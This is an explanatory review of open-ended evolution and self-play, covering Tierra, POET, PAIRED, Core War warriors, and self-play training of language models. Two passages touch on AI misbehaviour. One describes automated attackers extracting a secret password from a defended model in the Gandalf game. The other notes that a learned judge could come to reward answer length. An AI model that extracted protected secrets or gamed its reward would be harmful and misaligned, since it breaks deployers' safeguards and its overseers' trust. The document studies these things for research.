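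for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Whatever the observer knows now, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The system is learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artefact easier to predict. It is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. The loss ℓ(t, T) = T − t meets both conditions, where t is the number of artefacts seen and T is the position of the one being predicted. After ten artefacts, the loss is 10 for the 20th and 20 for the 30th, so the later artefact is harder to predict. After fifteen, the losses fall to 5 and 15.

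Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television to show why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. If the television shows random static, the observer soon learns the statistics of static. After that, no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the system is not novel. If somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels, new things keep appearing, but the earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one, so the system is not learnable.

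Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer, because observers differ in what they can predict. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended to an engineering student but not to a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them. AlphaZero's later policies may be so unusual that an average Go player can no longer learn from them, though an expert can. An oracle that knew perfect play and judged each policy by its results against that play would never find one novel.

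Learnability also depends on memory. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. If the reader forgets what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule becomes harder to follow, and learnability fails.

The verdict is still not arbitrary, because once a researcher has fixed the observer and the loss, an experiment can measure how well that observer predicts the system's later artefacts. The researcher must choose the loss without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's artefacts and invent more interesting ones.

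The conditions apply to endless sequences, but every experiment ends, so Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon τ. Their example is AdA, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They count AdA, AlphaGo and POET (described below) as open-ended to human observers, so by their definition artificial systems have shown open-ended evolution for a limited time.

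### Parasites in a computer's memory

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, remains the best-known attempt to let evolution run without a goal. Small programs copied themselves inside a shared computer memory and competed for space and processor time. Ray wrote the first program by hand in 80 instructions. Random errors altered the copies, and when the memory filled, the system removed old and faulty programs. Tierra had no fitness function, but programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants.

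Parasites soon appeared in Tierra. One had only 45 instructions and no copying code of its own, so it ran its neighbours' copying code. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Hyper-parasites appeared later. When a parasite tried to run a hyper-parasite's code, that code used the parasite's processor time to make more hyper-parasites. Ray had designed none of this. It was an arms race in the sense Dawkins and Krebs described, but after an initial period in which new strategies appeared quickly, Tierra's programs mostly produced variations on the same few strategies.

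Avida, a later system, placed programs on a two-dimensional grid and gave each one private memory. According to Sakana AI, it also rewarded programs for computation, which allowed complex logic to evolve. In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study a difficult operation that checks, bit by bit, whether two numbers match. The operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded.

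The simpler operations served as stepping stones, but the researchers had to choose them. Once a population had mastered every rewarded operation, there was little selection pressure to evolve another. Tierra didn't reward specific operations, but its programs had little to do except copy themselves and exploit one another.

Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution in 2014, which help to explain why such worlds run down. Hughes and colleagues summarise them:

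- individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce;
- their evolution must create new ways of meeting it;
- individuals must themselves decide how to interact with the world;
- the way the system represents individuals must not limit their potential complexity.

In Tierra, the first hosts gave parasites a new way to reproduce, and the parasites did the same for hyper-parasites. But programs added little that later programs could use, so new opportunities of this kind seem to have run out.

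Competing populations can also stop one another from evolving by disengaging or settling into an equilibrium. Selection for immediate success can miss better designs if the intermediate steps do worse than the present design.

### Rewarding difference

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, tackles the problem of missing steps by ignoring success. It scores a solution x by how far its behaviour is from that of its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, among the solutions found so far:

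ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ distance(x, μⱼ)

Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze. If it is rewarded for getting closer to the exit, it may get stuck in a dead end separated from the exit only by a wall. Novelty search instead rewards it for reaching places where no earlier robot has been, so the dead end soon stops earning reward. But many new behaviours are useless.

Quality-diversity search looks for solutions that are both good and different. Its standard algorithm, MAP-Elites (2015), first divides the possible behaviours into cells, for example by a robot's speed and how much it uses each leg. It then repeats these steps:

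1. Pick a stored solution at random and mutate it.
2. Test the result, recording its score and its cell.
3. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there.

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, compare this to judging ants against ants and cheetahs against cheetahs. If every animal competed on speed, there would be no ants. A low-scoring solution may survive in its own cell, and one of its descendants may later become the best solution in another. But when the designer fixes the cells in advance, the algorithm cannot detect kinds of difference the designer did not think of.

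### Evolving the environment

Both methods still search within a world that someone has built. In a 2017 experiment, mazes evolved alongside the programs that solved them. A program could reproduce if it solved a maze, and a maze could if at least one program solved it, according to *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025). This minimal criterion replaced a fitness function.

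POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (2019), applied a similar idea to simulated two-legged walkers crossing obstacle courses. It works as follows:

1. Start with an easy course and one agent, which together form a pair.
2. Choose pairs whose agents have made enough progress, and mutate their courses slightly to create new ones.
3. Discard any new course that is too easy or too hard for the current agents, and favour courses unlike those already stored.
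4. Give each accepted course its own agent, and train every agent on its own course. The training tries many small random changes to a policy and moves it towards those that score well.
5. From time to time, test agents on one another's courses. An agent that does better than the resident takes its place.
6. Remove the oldest pairs when there are too many, and return to step 2.

The transfers in step 5 mattered a great deal because a skill learned on one course could be what an agent needed to cross another. Hughes and colleagues note that agents eventually crossed courses that direct training on those courses could not solve. However, the result was a population of capable specialists rather than one general agent.

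Enhanced POET (2020) changed how the algorithm recognises a new course. The algorithm now compares how the agents rank on that course with how they rank on earlier ones, so nobody has to specify what makes courses different. Suppose agents A, B and C score 90, 60 and 30 on an old course. If they score 50, 40 and 10 on a new one, the new course is harder but ranks them in the same order. If they score 20, 40 and 70, the order is reversed, so the new course tests something different.

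PAIRED, introduced by Michael Dennis and colleagues in 2020, brings competition back by making the course designer a learner too. A designer that earned reward whenever an agent failed would simply build impossible mazes. PAIRED therefore uses two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, and rewards the designer for the difference between their scores, which estimates the protagonist's regret:

regret ≈ antagonist's score − protagonist's score

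The regret is zero if both agents fail an impossible maze or both solve an easy one. If the antagonist scores 0.9 and the protagonist 0.2, the regret is 0.7. The designer therefore learns to build mazes that are possible but that the protagonist has not yet mastered.

These algorithms choose tasks automatically, but only from a limited task space. An algorithm that designs mazes, for example, can only produce mazes. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its agents can cross every terrain its settings can describe. OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system, is designed to widen the space by using a language model to write new environments and rewards as code and to judge which tasks are interesting.

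### Digital Red Queen in full

*Digital Red Queen* (January 2026) combines self-play, quality-diversity search and a language model in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors compete in the memory of a simulated computer. The memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and the warriors take turns executing instructions. Because code and data share the same memory, a warrior can overwrite its rivals or itself. It can kill a rival's process by placing a "DAT" instruction where that process is about to execute. Some warriors scatter DAT instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others scan for enemies before attacking.

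Sakana AI starts each run with one warrior, w₀. In round t, the algorithm looks for a warrior wₜ that does best in a battle with the earlier champions:

1. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors or rewrites stored ones. Its instructions include a short manual for the programming language.
2. Each candidate fights the earlier champions together in the same memory, from random starting positions.
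3. MAP-Elites sorts the candidates by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each cell.
4. The best warrior becomes champion. Earlier champions stay as they are, and the next round begins.

In a battle of 𝒯 steps, N warriors compete for N points. At each step, the warriors still alive split N/𝒯 points equally. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. So a warrior scores more by surviving longer and by killing its rivals early.

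The search greatly improved on what the language model could do alone. A single warrior written without feedback beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average, and the best set of eight attempts together beat 22.1%. The specialists that Sakana AI evolved against individual human programs together beat 89.1%. The poor first attempts make it unlikely that the model was just repeating human programs from its training data.

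Those specialists were brittle, as the earlier comparison of fixed and changing opponents showed. The multi-round version, which Sakana AI started from 96 different human-written programs, produced more robust champions, including a warrior that combined self-copying with bombing. Keeping a diverse set of candidates also helped. When Sakana AI put every candidate in a single cell, so that only the best survived, performance dropped, especially in later rounds.

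To track behaviour, Sakana AI listed each champion's scores against the 317 human-written programs kept for testing. Over the rounds, these lists became more alike between separate runs and changed less from one round to the next within a run. The code, however, stayed about as varied across runs, as measured by a model that turns text into numbers.

### Does convergence count against open-endedness?

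Similarity between runs is weak evidence against open-endedness, because separate lineages can evolve the same useful trait and then go on to evolve different ones. Mammals and insects, for example, evolved eyes independently, and both continued to evolve. The convergence in Core War was also slight, and Sakana AI could detect it only by combining many runs.

The slowing within each run is a bigger problem. Part of it comes from the method, since each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition. The fitted trend implies that behaviour would take an exponential number of rounds to converge completely, so change may never quite stop. But Hughes and colleagues' definition requires later artefacts to keep getting harder to predict, and behaviour that changes less and less becomes easier to predict.

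An observer who looked at the code might judge differently, because the programs were still written in many ways. But different code for nearly the same behaviour is an easy kind of novelty to produce, much like the endless near-identical entities in Hintze's model. The measure of behaviour could also miss some novelty, because it records only results against human programs. A warrior could invent a trick that mattered only against other evolved warriors, and the measure would not detect it.

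Core War could in principle support any computation, but Sakana AI limited each warrior's code to 100 instructions and each battle to 80,000 steps. Experiments with longer programs and runs would show whether the slowing comes from competition itself or from these limits. The experiment is good evidence that an arms race can make programs more robust, but not that it can keep producing new behaviour.

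### Archives on both sides

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna and colleagues compared three versions of self-play in which a language model writes the programs for both sides of a contest. In the first, the model tries to improve a single program per side after each match. The second stores any program that the model judges to be new, however badly it plays. The third, quality-diversity self-play, also stores new programs, but when a program resembles a stored one, this version keeps only the better of the two. Because the language model judges novelty, nobody has to define beforehand which programs count as similar.

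They tested these methods on Car Tag, in which a pursuer chases an evader, and on Gandalf, in which an attacker tries to extract a secret password from a language model. In Car Tag, the search covered methods from several branches of computer science, and both quality-diversity self-play and the single-program version outperformed strong human designs. In Gandalf, the attackers broke through six increasingly strong levels of defence, and the system could then patch the weaknesses it had found.

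A language model can jump between strategies that small mutations would rarely connect. But many of the strategies in Car Tag used established techniques, such as tree search and reinforcement learning. Applying a known method to a new game is useful, but it is much easier than inventing the method. The model's judgment of what is interesting may also limit which strategies it keeps.

Anne and colleagues built a more general algorithm, GAME, which evolves a varied set of strategies for one side, freezes a selection of them as opponents, and then does the same for the other side. Their main test was a battle game with 160 units a side, including archers, cavalry and healers. They used a vision model to compare videos of the battles and identify which behaviours were different. In one of three runs, the Red side increasingly attacked weak archers, and the Blue side responded by healing its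 archers more often.

To measure open-endedness, Anne and colleagues counted a strategy as new if it produced a new ranking of its opponents, as in Enhanced POET. In the standard versions, about 80% of strategies were new in the second and third generations, but this fell to about 60% by the 20th. A version that started every generation from scratch stayed at around 90%, which they call the only sign of true open-endedness in the experiment.

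That sign is hard to interpret. With 1,000 opponents to rank, a small change in results could produce a new ranking. The version that started from scratch also did not achieve the best quality or diversity, and constant novelty is less impressive if each generation has to relearn the basics. Carrying solutions forward helped the search build on earlier solutions but kept it closer to them.

A longer version of the paper added a card game and soft robots that wrestle. In it, Anne and colleagues conclude that the search spaces still limit how open-ended the discoveries can be.

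In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) changed how GAME chooses the frozen opponents. The new method plays all the stored strategies against the previous opponents and picks strategies whose results rank those opponents differently. In a game where a fast but clumsy cat chases a slow but agile mouse, this raised the best cat's typical win rate from 42.0% to 56.7%.

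The researchers also counted the fewest opponents needed to beat every strategy in a final set of 50 at least once. A large number would mean that the set contained many different ways to win. Even with better opponents, the typical number was never more than three in Pong, cat-and-mouse and a game with two pursuers and two evaders. Anne and colleagues say that all three games lacked open-endedness, and suggest that either the games or the small neural networks were too simple.

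### An archive without opponents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, keeps an archive of coding agents but does not pit them against each other. It starts with one agent built around a language model. The system repeatedly picks an agent from the archive, has it rewrite part of its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Working versions join the archive, including some that score worse than their parents, because a later improvement may depend on them. The language model's weights do not change.

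The best agent's score on a set of real software-repair tasks rose from 20% to 50%, and a version that kept only the latest agent improved less. This suggests that keeping earlier agents as stepping stones can drive progress without competition. But the tasks stayed the same throughout, so an agent that solved all of them would have no room to improve. Adding rivals that also improve would be one way to keep the tasks changing, but rivals can run out of new tasks too, as in the small games above.

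## Does self-play make language models more capable?

Self-play has raised small language models' scores on tests of mathematics and science, even when the models practised only simple games. The gains are largest in models with little training beyond predicting text. In one comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems did slightly better than self-play on games.

### How a language model plays itself

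A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hongler and Emil write the probability that a model gives to a text as the product

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

A model that can predict the next token can also generate text by sampling one token after another. In pre-training, developers train the model on a huge body of human text to make its predictions more accurate. The result is a base model, which continues a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Further training turns it into a chatbot or a reasoning model.

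In self-play, the language model is the policy. It observes a text description of the situation, and its action is a complete written response, usually some reasoning followed by a move or an answer. One model can play both sides because the instructions specify its role.

The main alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model answers questions that people have collected, and a program compares its answers with the correct ones. In a common version, the model answers each question several times, and answer i gets the advantage

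Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. RLVR therefore needs a steady supply of questions at the right difficulty, which self-play could provide without people writing them.

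### Two copies play a game

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had language models play three games as text: noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation in which players trade resources that they value differently. The training loop works as follows:

1. The program picks a game and starts a match.
2. The model reads the position and writes out its reasoning and a move. The program makes the move and shows the new position to the same model, now playing the other side.
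3. At the end, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.
4. The program keeps a running average b of past rewards for each game and role, and subtracts it from the new reward R.
5. Training makes responses from better-than-usual games more likely, including the reasoning in them. The updated model then plays both sides of the next matches.

The fourth step is needed because one role may be easier than the other. After each match, b becomes 0.95b + 0.05R. If the first player at noughts and crosses averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%.

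### Do simple games improve mathematics?

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning game transcripts from a larger model. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
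| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play improved all the starting models, but it helped base models much more than those with further training. The three base models improved by 8 to 10.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, improved by 2 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, improved by 1.4. An instruction-tuned 4B Qwen model also gained only one or two points.

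One likely reason is that base models have more to learn about giving an orderly answer. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained 4B model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses, fewer than a player that moved at random (24.5%). It won only 0.2% of its games of Pig, a dice game, while a copy trained only on noughts and crosses won 97.6%. A model can't learn much about dice from noughts and crosses, so the copy had probably learned mainly to produce legal moves. Across six different games, the instruction-tuned version won 57.6% of the time without any self-play, almost as often as the best self-play model (59.5%).

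Imitating game transcripts should also teach a model to answer in an orderly way, so the difference between the last two columns, 3.5 to 6.8 points, is a better estimate of what self-play itself adds to a base model. When Liu and colleagues repeated the 4B comparison with three random seeds, the averages varied by only about half a point, so this part of the gain is probably real.

They also looked for habits of reasoning that the model used in both games and maths, using GPT-4.1 to classify 290 poker games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected value in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which is unsurprising because few maths problems involve a gamble. These figures are consistent with transfer from games, but showing that games were the cause would require the same counts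 for a model that had improved at maths without playing any games.

The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is less favourable to self-play. Liu and colleagues trained the 4B base model by RLVR on a standard set of maths problems and got an average of 46.0, compared with 44.5 for self-play. RLVR followed by self-play gave the best result, about 48. They did not test whether an equal amount of extra RLVR would have done as well, so the two-point gain over RLVR alone could come from longer training. Still, self-play came within 1.5 points of RLVR without using any maths problems, which is a good result. It gives developers a reason to try games when they lack good problems, but little reason to prefer them otherwise.

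### Is it the rival that helps?

Liu and colleagues also trained the 4B model on Kuhn poker against fixed opponents. Its benchmark average rose from 34.0 to 43.4 after self-play, but fell to 33.4 after training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and to 29.6 after training against Mistral Small 3. The model trained against Gemini eventually won 62.5% of their games, so it learned to beat a stronger model without improving on the benchmarks.

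Training against Gemini comes close to the control missing from Hill's work with attackers and defenders, a skilled opponent that doesn't learn. But Gemini was too strong for the learner, which still had a win rate of zero against it after 16 steps of training. In self-play, the learner won about half its games throughout. The result therefore supports using opponents of suitable strength at least as much as it supports using opponents that improve.

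*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern, starting from Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained to reason. A version trained on noughts and crosses against a fixed expert became better at that game than the self-play version, but worse at Connect Four. A version trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored exactly zero at all five other games. Even a weak player should win occasionally, so this model had probably stopped producing valid moves in those games.

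The MARSHAL experiments also included a cooperative game, Hanabi, in which two players see each other's cards but not their own and share a score for playing cards in the right order. Copies of the model practised a small version of the game, and both received the same reward. If self-play were useful because of competition, this model should have gained less than those trained on competitive games.

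| Training | Alone | In a debate | In a cooperative team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Noughts and crosses | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The scores are averages over seven maths and question-answering benchmarks. Copies of the model argue for different answers in the debate system and work on a problem together in the cooperative one. The Hanabi model did about as well as the competitive ones, except that it gained slightly less in debate. Liu and colleagues mention another project, ViGaL, in which practice at single-player games improved a model's mathematics. Playing against a rival is therefore one of several useful kinds of practice.

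The average gains for a model working alone are also less convincing than they look. For the model trained on all three games, about 85% of the total gain came from one benchmark, AQUA, where its score rose from 39.8% to 52.0%. The untrained model scored 80.7% on AQUA inside the debate system, so its low score when working alone may reflect how it gave its answers more than its ability at algebra. The trained model scored lower than the untrained one on difficult competition maths and graduate-level science.

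The improvement in groups was more consistent. Yuan and colleagues sorted the debate system's failures on the science questions and found that coordination failures, such as ignoring another copy's argument, fell by 11.5%. Practice at working out what another player intends may well make a model better at using a partner's answer. Training on games thus helped with a different kind of task, though that task still consists of exchanging messages with copies of the same model.

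### One role sets problems for another

Once both sides play noughts and crosses well, they have little left to learn from it. In a second kind of self-play, the model acts as both problem-setter and solver, so the tasks can change. The setter benefits from posing problems that the solver finds hard, but it doesn't win a match.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used problems about short computer programs. Each problem has a program, an input and an output, and the solver must work out one of these from the others. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. One round of training works as follows:

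1. As setter, the model sees some of its earlier problems and writes a new one unlike them.
2. Python runs the program. If it works, its output supplies the correct answer. If it fails, the problem is thrown out.
3. As solver, the same model tries the problem several times, and Python checks its answers.
4. The solver gets a reward for each correct answer. The setter's reward depends on the share s of attempts that succeeded: it is 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise.
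5. Training updates the model in both roles, and the new problem goes into the store.

The setter's reward appears to favour problems that are almost impossible. But such a problem is likely to defeat every attempt and earn nothing. If the solver makes n independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the setter's expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, the average reward is highest, at 0.65, when the solver's chance of getting the problem right (p) is about 26%. It falls to 0.50 when p is 50% and to 0.29 when p is 5%. Like the regret reward in PAIRED, the formula discourages problems that nobody can solve.

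Zhao and colleagues report average gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Practice on programming problems also improved mathematics. The 7B coding model gained 15.2 points on maths tests, and an ordinary 7B model gained 10.9. Coding models trained by RLVR on human-written problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. By this comparison, training on problems the model set itself transferred much better than training on human-written ones, though the models also differed in other ways.

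R-Zero, also from 2025, later extended the approach by using majority voting in place of a program that checks answers. The solver answers a question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Self-play SWE-RL applied the approach to software repair, with one role inserting bugs and the other fixing them, so that the software's own tests can serve as a checker.

If a model makes the same mistake in six of ten attempts, majority voting treats the mistake as the right answer and rewards it. Checking an answer about a program's output by running the program in Python avoids this error, but doesn't show whether the problem was worth setting.

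### New abilities or better use of old ones?

An independent test of Absolute Zero suggests that it mainly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The self-play models did better than their base models when k was small, but worse when k was large.

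An invented example shows how training can make a model more dependable but less versatile. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 5%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B only 0.1%. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 17.5% to about 45%. With a hundred attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has less than a 10% chance of solving B.

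The drop at large k was not statistically significant, and Chae and colleagues think that self-play preserved the base model's range better than standard RLVR does. They also argue that self-play can't produce solutions to which the base model gives no probability. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. But training can only reinforce an answer that the model has found at least once, so in practice self-play is also very unlikely to teach a solution that the model would find once in a billion attempts.

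Chae and colleagues also found that the models' responses became less varied during training. They measured variety by entropy, which is low when a model nearly always chooses the same next token. Entropy fell more slowly when they stopped training the problem-setting role.

Tuning the difficulty did not help either. Chae and colleagues changed the setter's reward to peak when the solver succeeded half the time, as in R-Zero. This should give the strongest training signal, but final accuracy fell by 2%. They tested only models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

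### When no program can check the answer

No program can decide which of two essays is better, so a learned judge has to replace the checker. The judge may still be good enough to train a stronger solver, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. For example, Hongler and Emil note that a model may recognise a valid proof that it couldn't find itself. But a fixed judge will eventually fail to distinguish the solver's good answers from its better ones. Two systems from 2026 therefore change the judging as well.

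Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, trained the judge itself. Each iteration has three stages:

1. The setter writes tasks, the solver answers each one several times, and the judge scores the answers from 0 to 1. The setter earns more when the scores are low, but loses reward for near-duplicate tasks.
2. The updated setter writes a larger set of tasks. The program keeps those on which the solver's scores vary most and trains the solver to raise its scores.
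3. The judge trains on pairs of answers whose order it doesn't get to decide. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the setter's, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts counts as better than one written in a single attempt.

The judge learns by reducing −log σ(J₊ − J₋), where J₊ and J₋ are its scores for the better and worse answers, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which has the same form as the Elo formula. If the judge scores the better answer one point higher, σ gives that answer a 73% chance of being preferred.

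Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero, tested on base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, outperformed earlier self-play methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without. J-Zero kept improving for at least ten iterations, while the earlier methods, R-Zero and the related system G-Zero, got worse after two. Their decline suggests that self-play without a reliable checker can make a model worse, though the researchers who reported it were promoting a rival method.

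The "Zero" in the name also needs qualifying, because the judge began as an existing reward model, a network that developers had already trained to score answers. The loop therefore started with a good deal of outside judgement. The judge could also learn from its new training pairs to reward length, since an answer assembled from parts may be longer as well as better. The setter, unlike the one in Absolute Zero, earns the most for a well-formed task that nobody can answer. The second stage keeps most such tasks out of the solver's training, but nothing in the reward stops the setter from drifting towards them.

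*Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a different arrangement, called HOTE, for models that search the web and write research reports. The judge is a fixed Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, but its marking criteria change. In each round, the solver writes eight reports per question. The judge compares them, adds criteria for strengths and faults the old list missed, and scores them. It then summarises the solver's weaknesses, and the setter writes new questions aimed at those weaknesses. The setter earns reward for a weakness only if at least one report avoids it, which again rules out tasks the solver has no chance of completing.

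Half of the questions in each round came from an existing collection. Piao and colleagues also trained the same 8B starting model on that collection with ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over three benchmarks, the starting model scored 48.5, three versions of ordinary reinforcement learning scored 55.4 to 56.6, and HOTE scored 59.1. Two earlier systems with a problem-setter, SPICE and Dr. Zero, did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, scoring 55.4 and 56.3.

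Self-play accounts for only part of HOTE's lead. Unlike the other methods, HOTE also trained on some questions without web search, which improved its results. But when Piao and colleagues stopped training the setter, or left out the changing criteria, progress levelled off earlier. With a fixed setter, the solver's scores on the new questions kept rising, which means the questions were becoming too easy. The setter also tended to write about one topic until the researchers gave it different combinations of earlier questions to work from.

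HOTE's progress slowed too. Its average rose from 58.0 after 1,200 training steps to 59.1 after 1,300, 59.6 after 1,400 and 59.9 after 1,500. Piao and colleagues suspect that model size sets the limit. Liu and colleagues also saw their gains level off with longer training on games, and concluded that more training alone would probably help little.

### The objection from human text

The most general AI systems of 2026 were first trained to predict human text, a process with no opponent. This is the strongest objection to the idea that competition leads to general ability, because a pre-trained model can already discuss law, write a program and explain a joke before anyone trains it against a rival.

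The objection also applies to the self-play experiments, since all of them started from pre-trained models. "Zero data" means that people supplied no further problems or answers. A network with random weights could not begin this way, because if it chose at random among 150,000 possible tokens, its chance of writing one particular ten-token move would be about 1 in 10⁵². AlphaZero could start from random play because its program limited it to legal moves and every game produced a result. Among the earlier systems, AlphaStar is a closer comparison, and it did very badly without human games to imitate.

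Self-play experiments have also involved far less training than pre-training does. The SPIRAL run on the 4B model took about 25 hours on eight graphics processors and, by a rough count, produced less than a billion tokens. Qwen3's developers say they pre-trained its models on about 36 trillion tokens. Self-play at that scale might achieve far more, but the small experiments levelled off well before they ran out of computing power, so one can't assume that it would.

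Human text is partly a product of rivalry, as a defender of competition could point out, because scientists, companies and writers have long tried to outdo each other. But people also wrote to teach, to cooperate and to pass the time, and a model can learn from what they wrote without repeating the competition. Like each new generation of humans, a pre-trained model starts from an accumulated culture, which self-play alone would have to reinvent.

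### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human text will not be enough. They say that high-quality human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over long periods, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program.

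Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that if a system ever becomes more capable than people, it may have little left to learn from problems written by people. Developers might then need another source of tasks, but the argument doesn't show that a system could have reached that point without human text. AlphaProof itself began with human proofs.

Learning from experience is also a broader idea than competition, because an agent can learn from sources that aren't opponents, such as a proof checker, a laboratory instrument or a customer's reply. Absolute Zero's successes support Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from experience more than they support the hypothesis about rivals, since the essential feedback came from running Python code.

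Several groups are pursuing this approach with language models. Absolute Zero came from Tsinghua University and its partners, HOTE from IQuest Research and Zhejiang University, and J-Zero from KAIST in South Korea, with one researcher from Google DeepMind. Their models are small by current standards, and the results don't show how the largest developers train theirs. OpenAI and DeepSeek have said that reinforcement learning improved the reasoning of their o1 and R1 models, but according to Liu and colleagues, that kind of training relies on problems that people have collected. Knowing that a company uses reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to tell whether its model has trained against a copy of itself.

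## How do agents trained by self-play fail against unfamiliar opponents?

An agent can beat every earlier version of itself and still lose to a weak opponent whose play resembles none of them. Researchers have trained such opponents to beat agents in simulated wrestling and football, and later in Go. Agents that learn to cooperate with copies of themselves have a similar problem when they work with people.

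### What training never visits

Training corrects a policy's mistakes only in the situations it meets. If d(s) is the share of training spent in situation s, and e(s) is the size of the policy's error there, training in effect tries to reduce

Σ d(s) e(s)

If a situation never comes up in training, d(s) = 0, so training will not correct the policy there, even if it is badly wrong. In self-play, the agent and its earlier versions determine which situations come up.

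Copies also share mistakes. Suppose a Go program's network rates a certain kind of group as safe when it is not. Its opponent has the same network, so it does not attack the group, and no lost game exposes the error. Random exploration helps, but it is unlikely to find an error that takes fifty well-chosen moves to punish.

Adversarial policies learn to beat one particular agent. Their results give a lower bound on that agent's exploitability, or how far it falls short of a Nash equilibrium, because a better attacker might exploit it more.

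### Winning by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked the simulated humanoids that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. They kept the victim's policy fixed, so the attacker faced an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the victim as part of the environment. The attacker received a reward only for winning and trained for 20 million steps, while the victims had trained for at least 680 million.

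In one game, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker collapsed and never stood up, yet it won 86% of the time because the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observations of the blocker with fixed values from a typical starting position.

| Runner | Wins for a normal blocker | Wins for the adversarial blocker |
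|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see the blocker | 78% | 1% at most |

When the runner could not see the blocker, it did worse against a normal opponent but became almost immune to the adversarial one. Seeing the adversarial blocker's posture therefore caused the runner to fail. Unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

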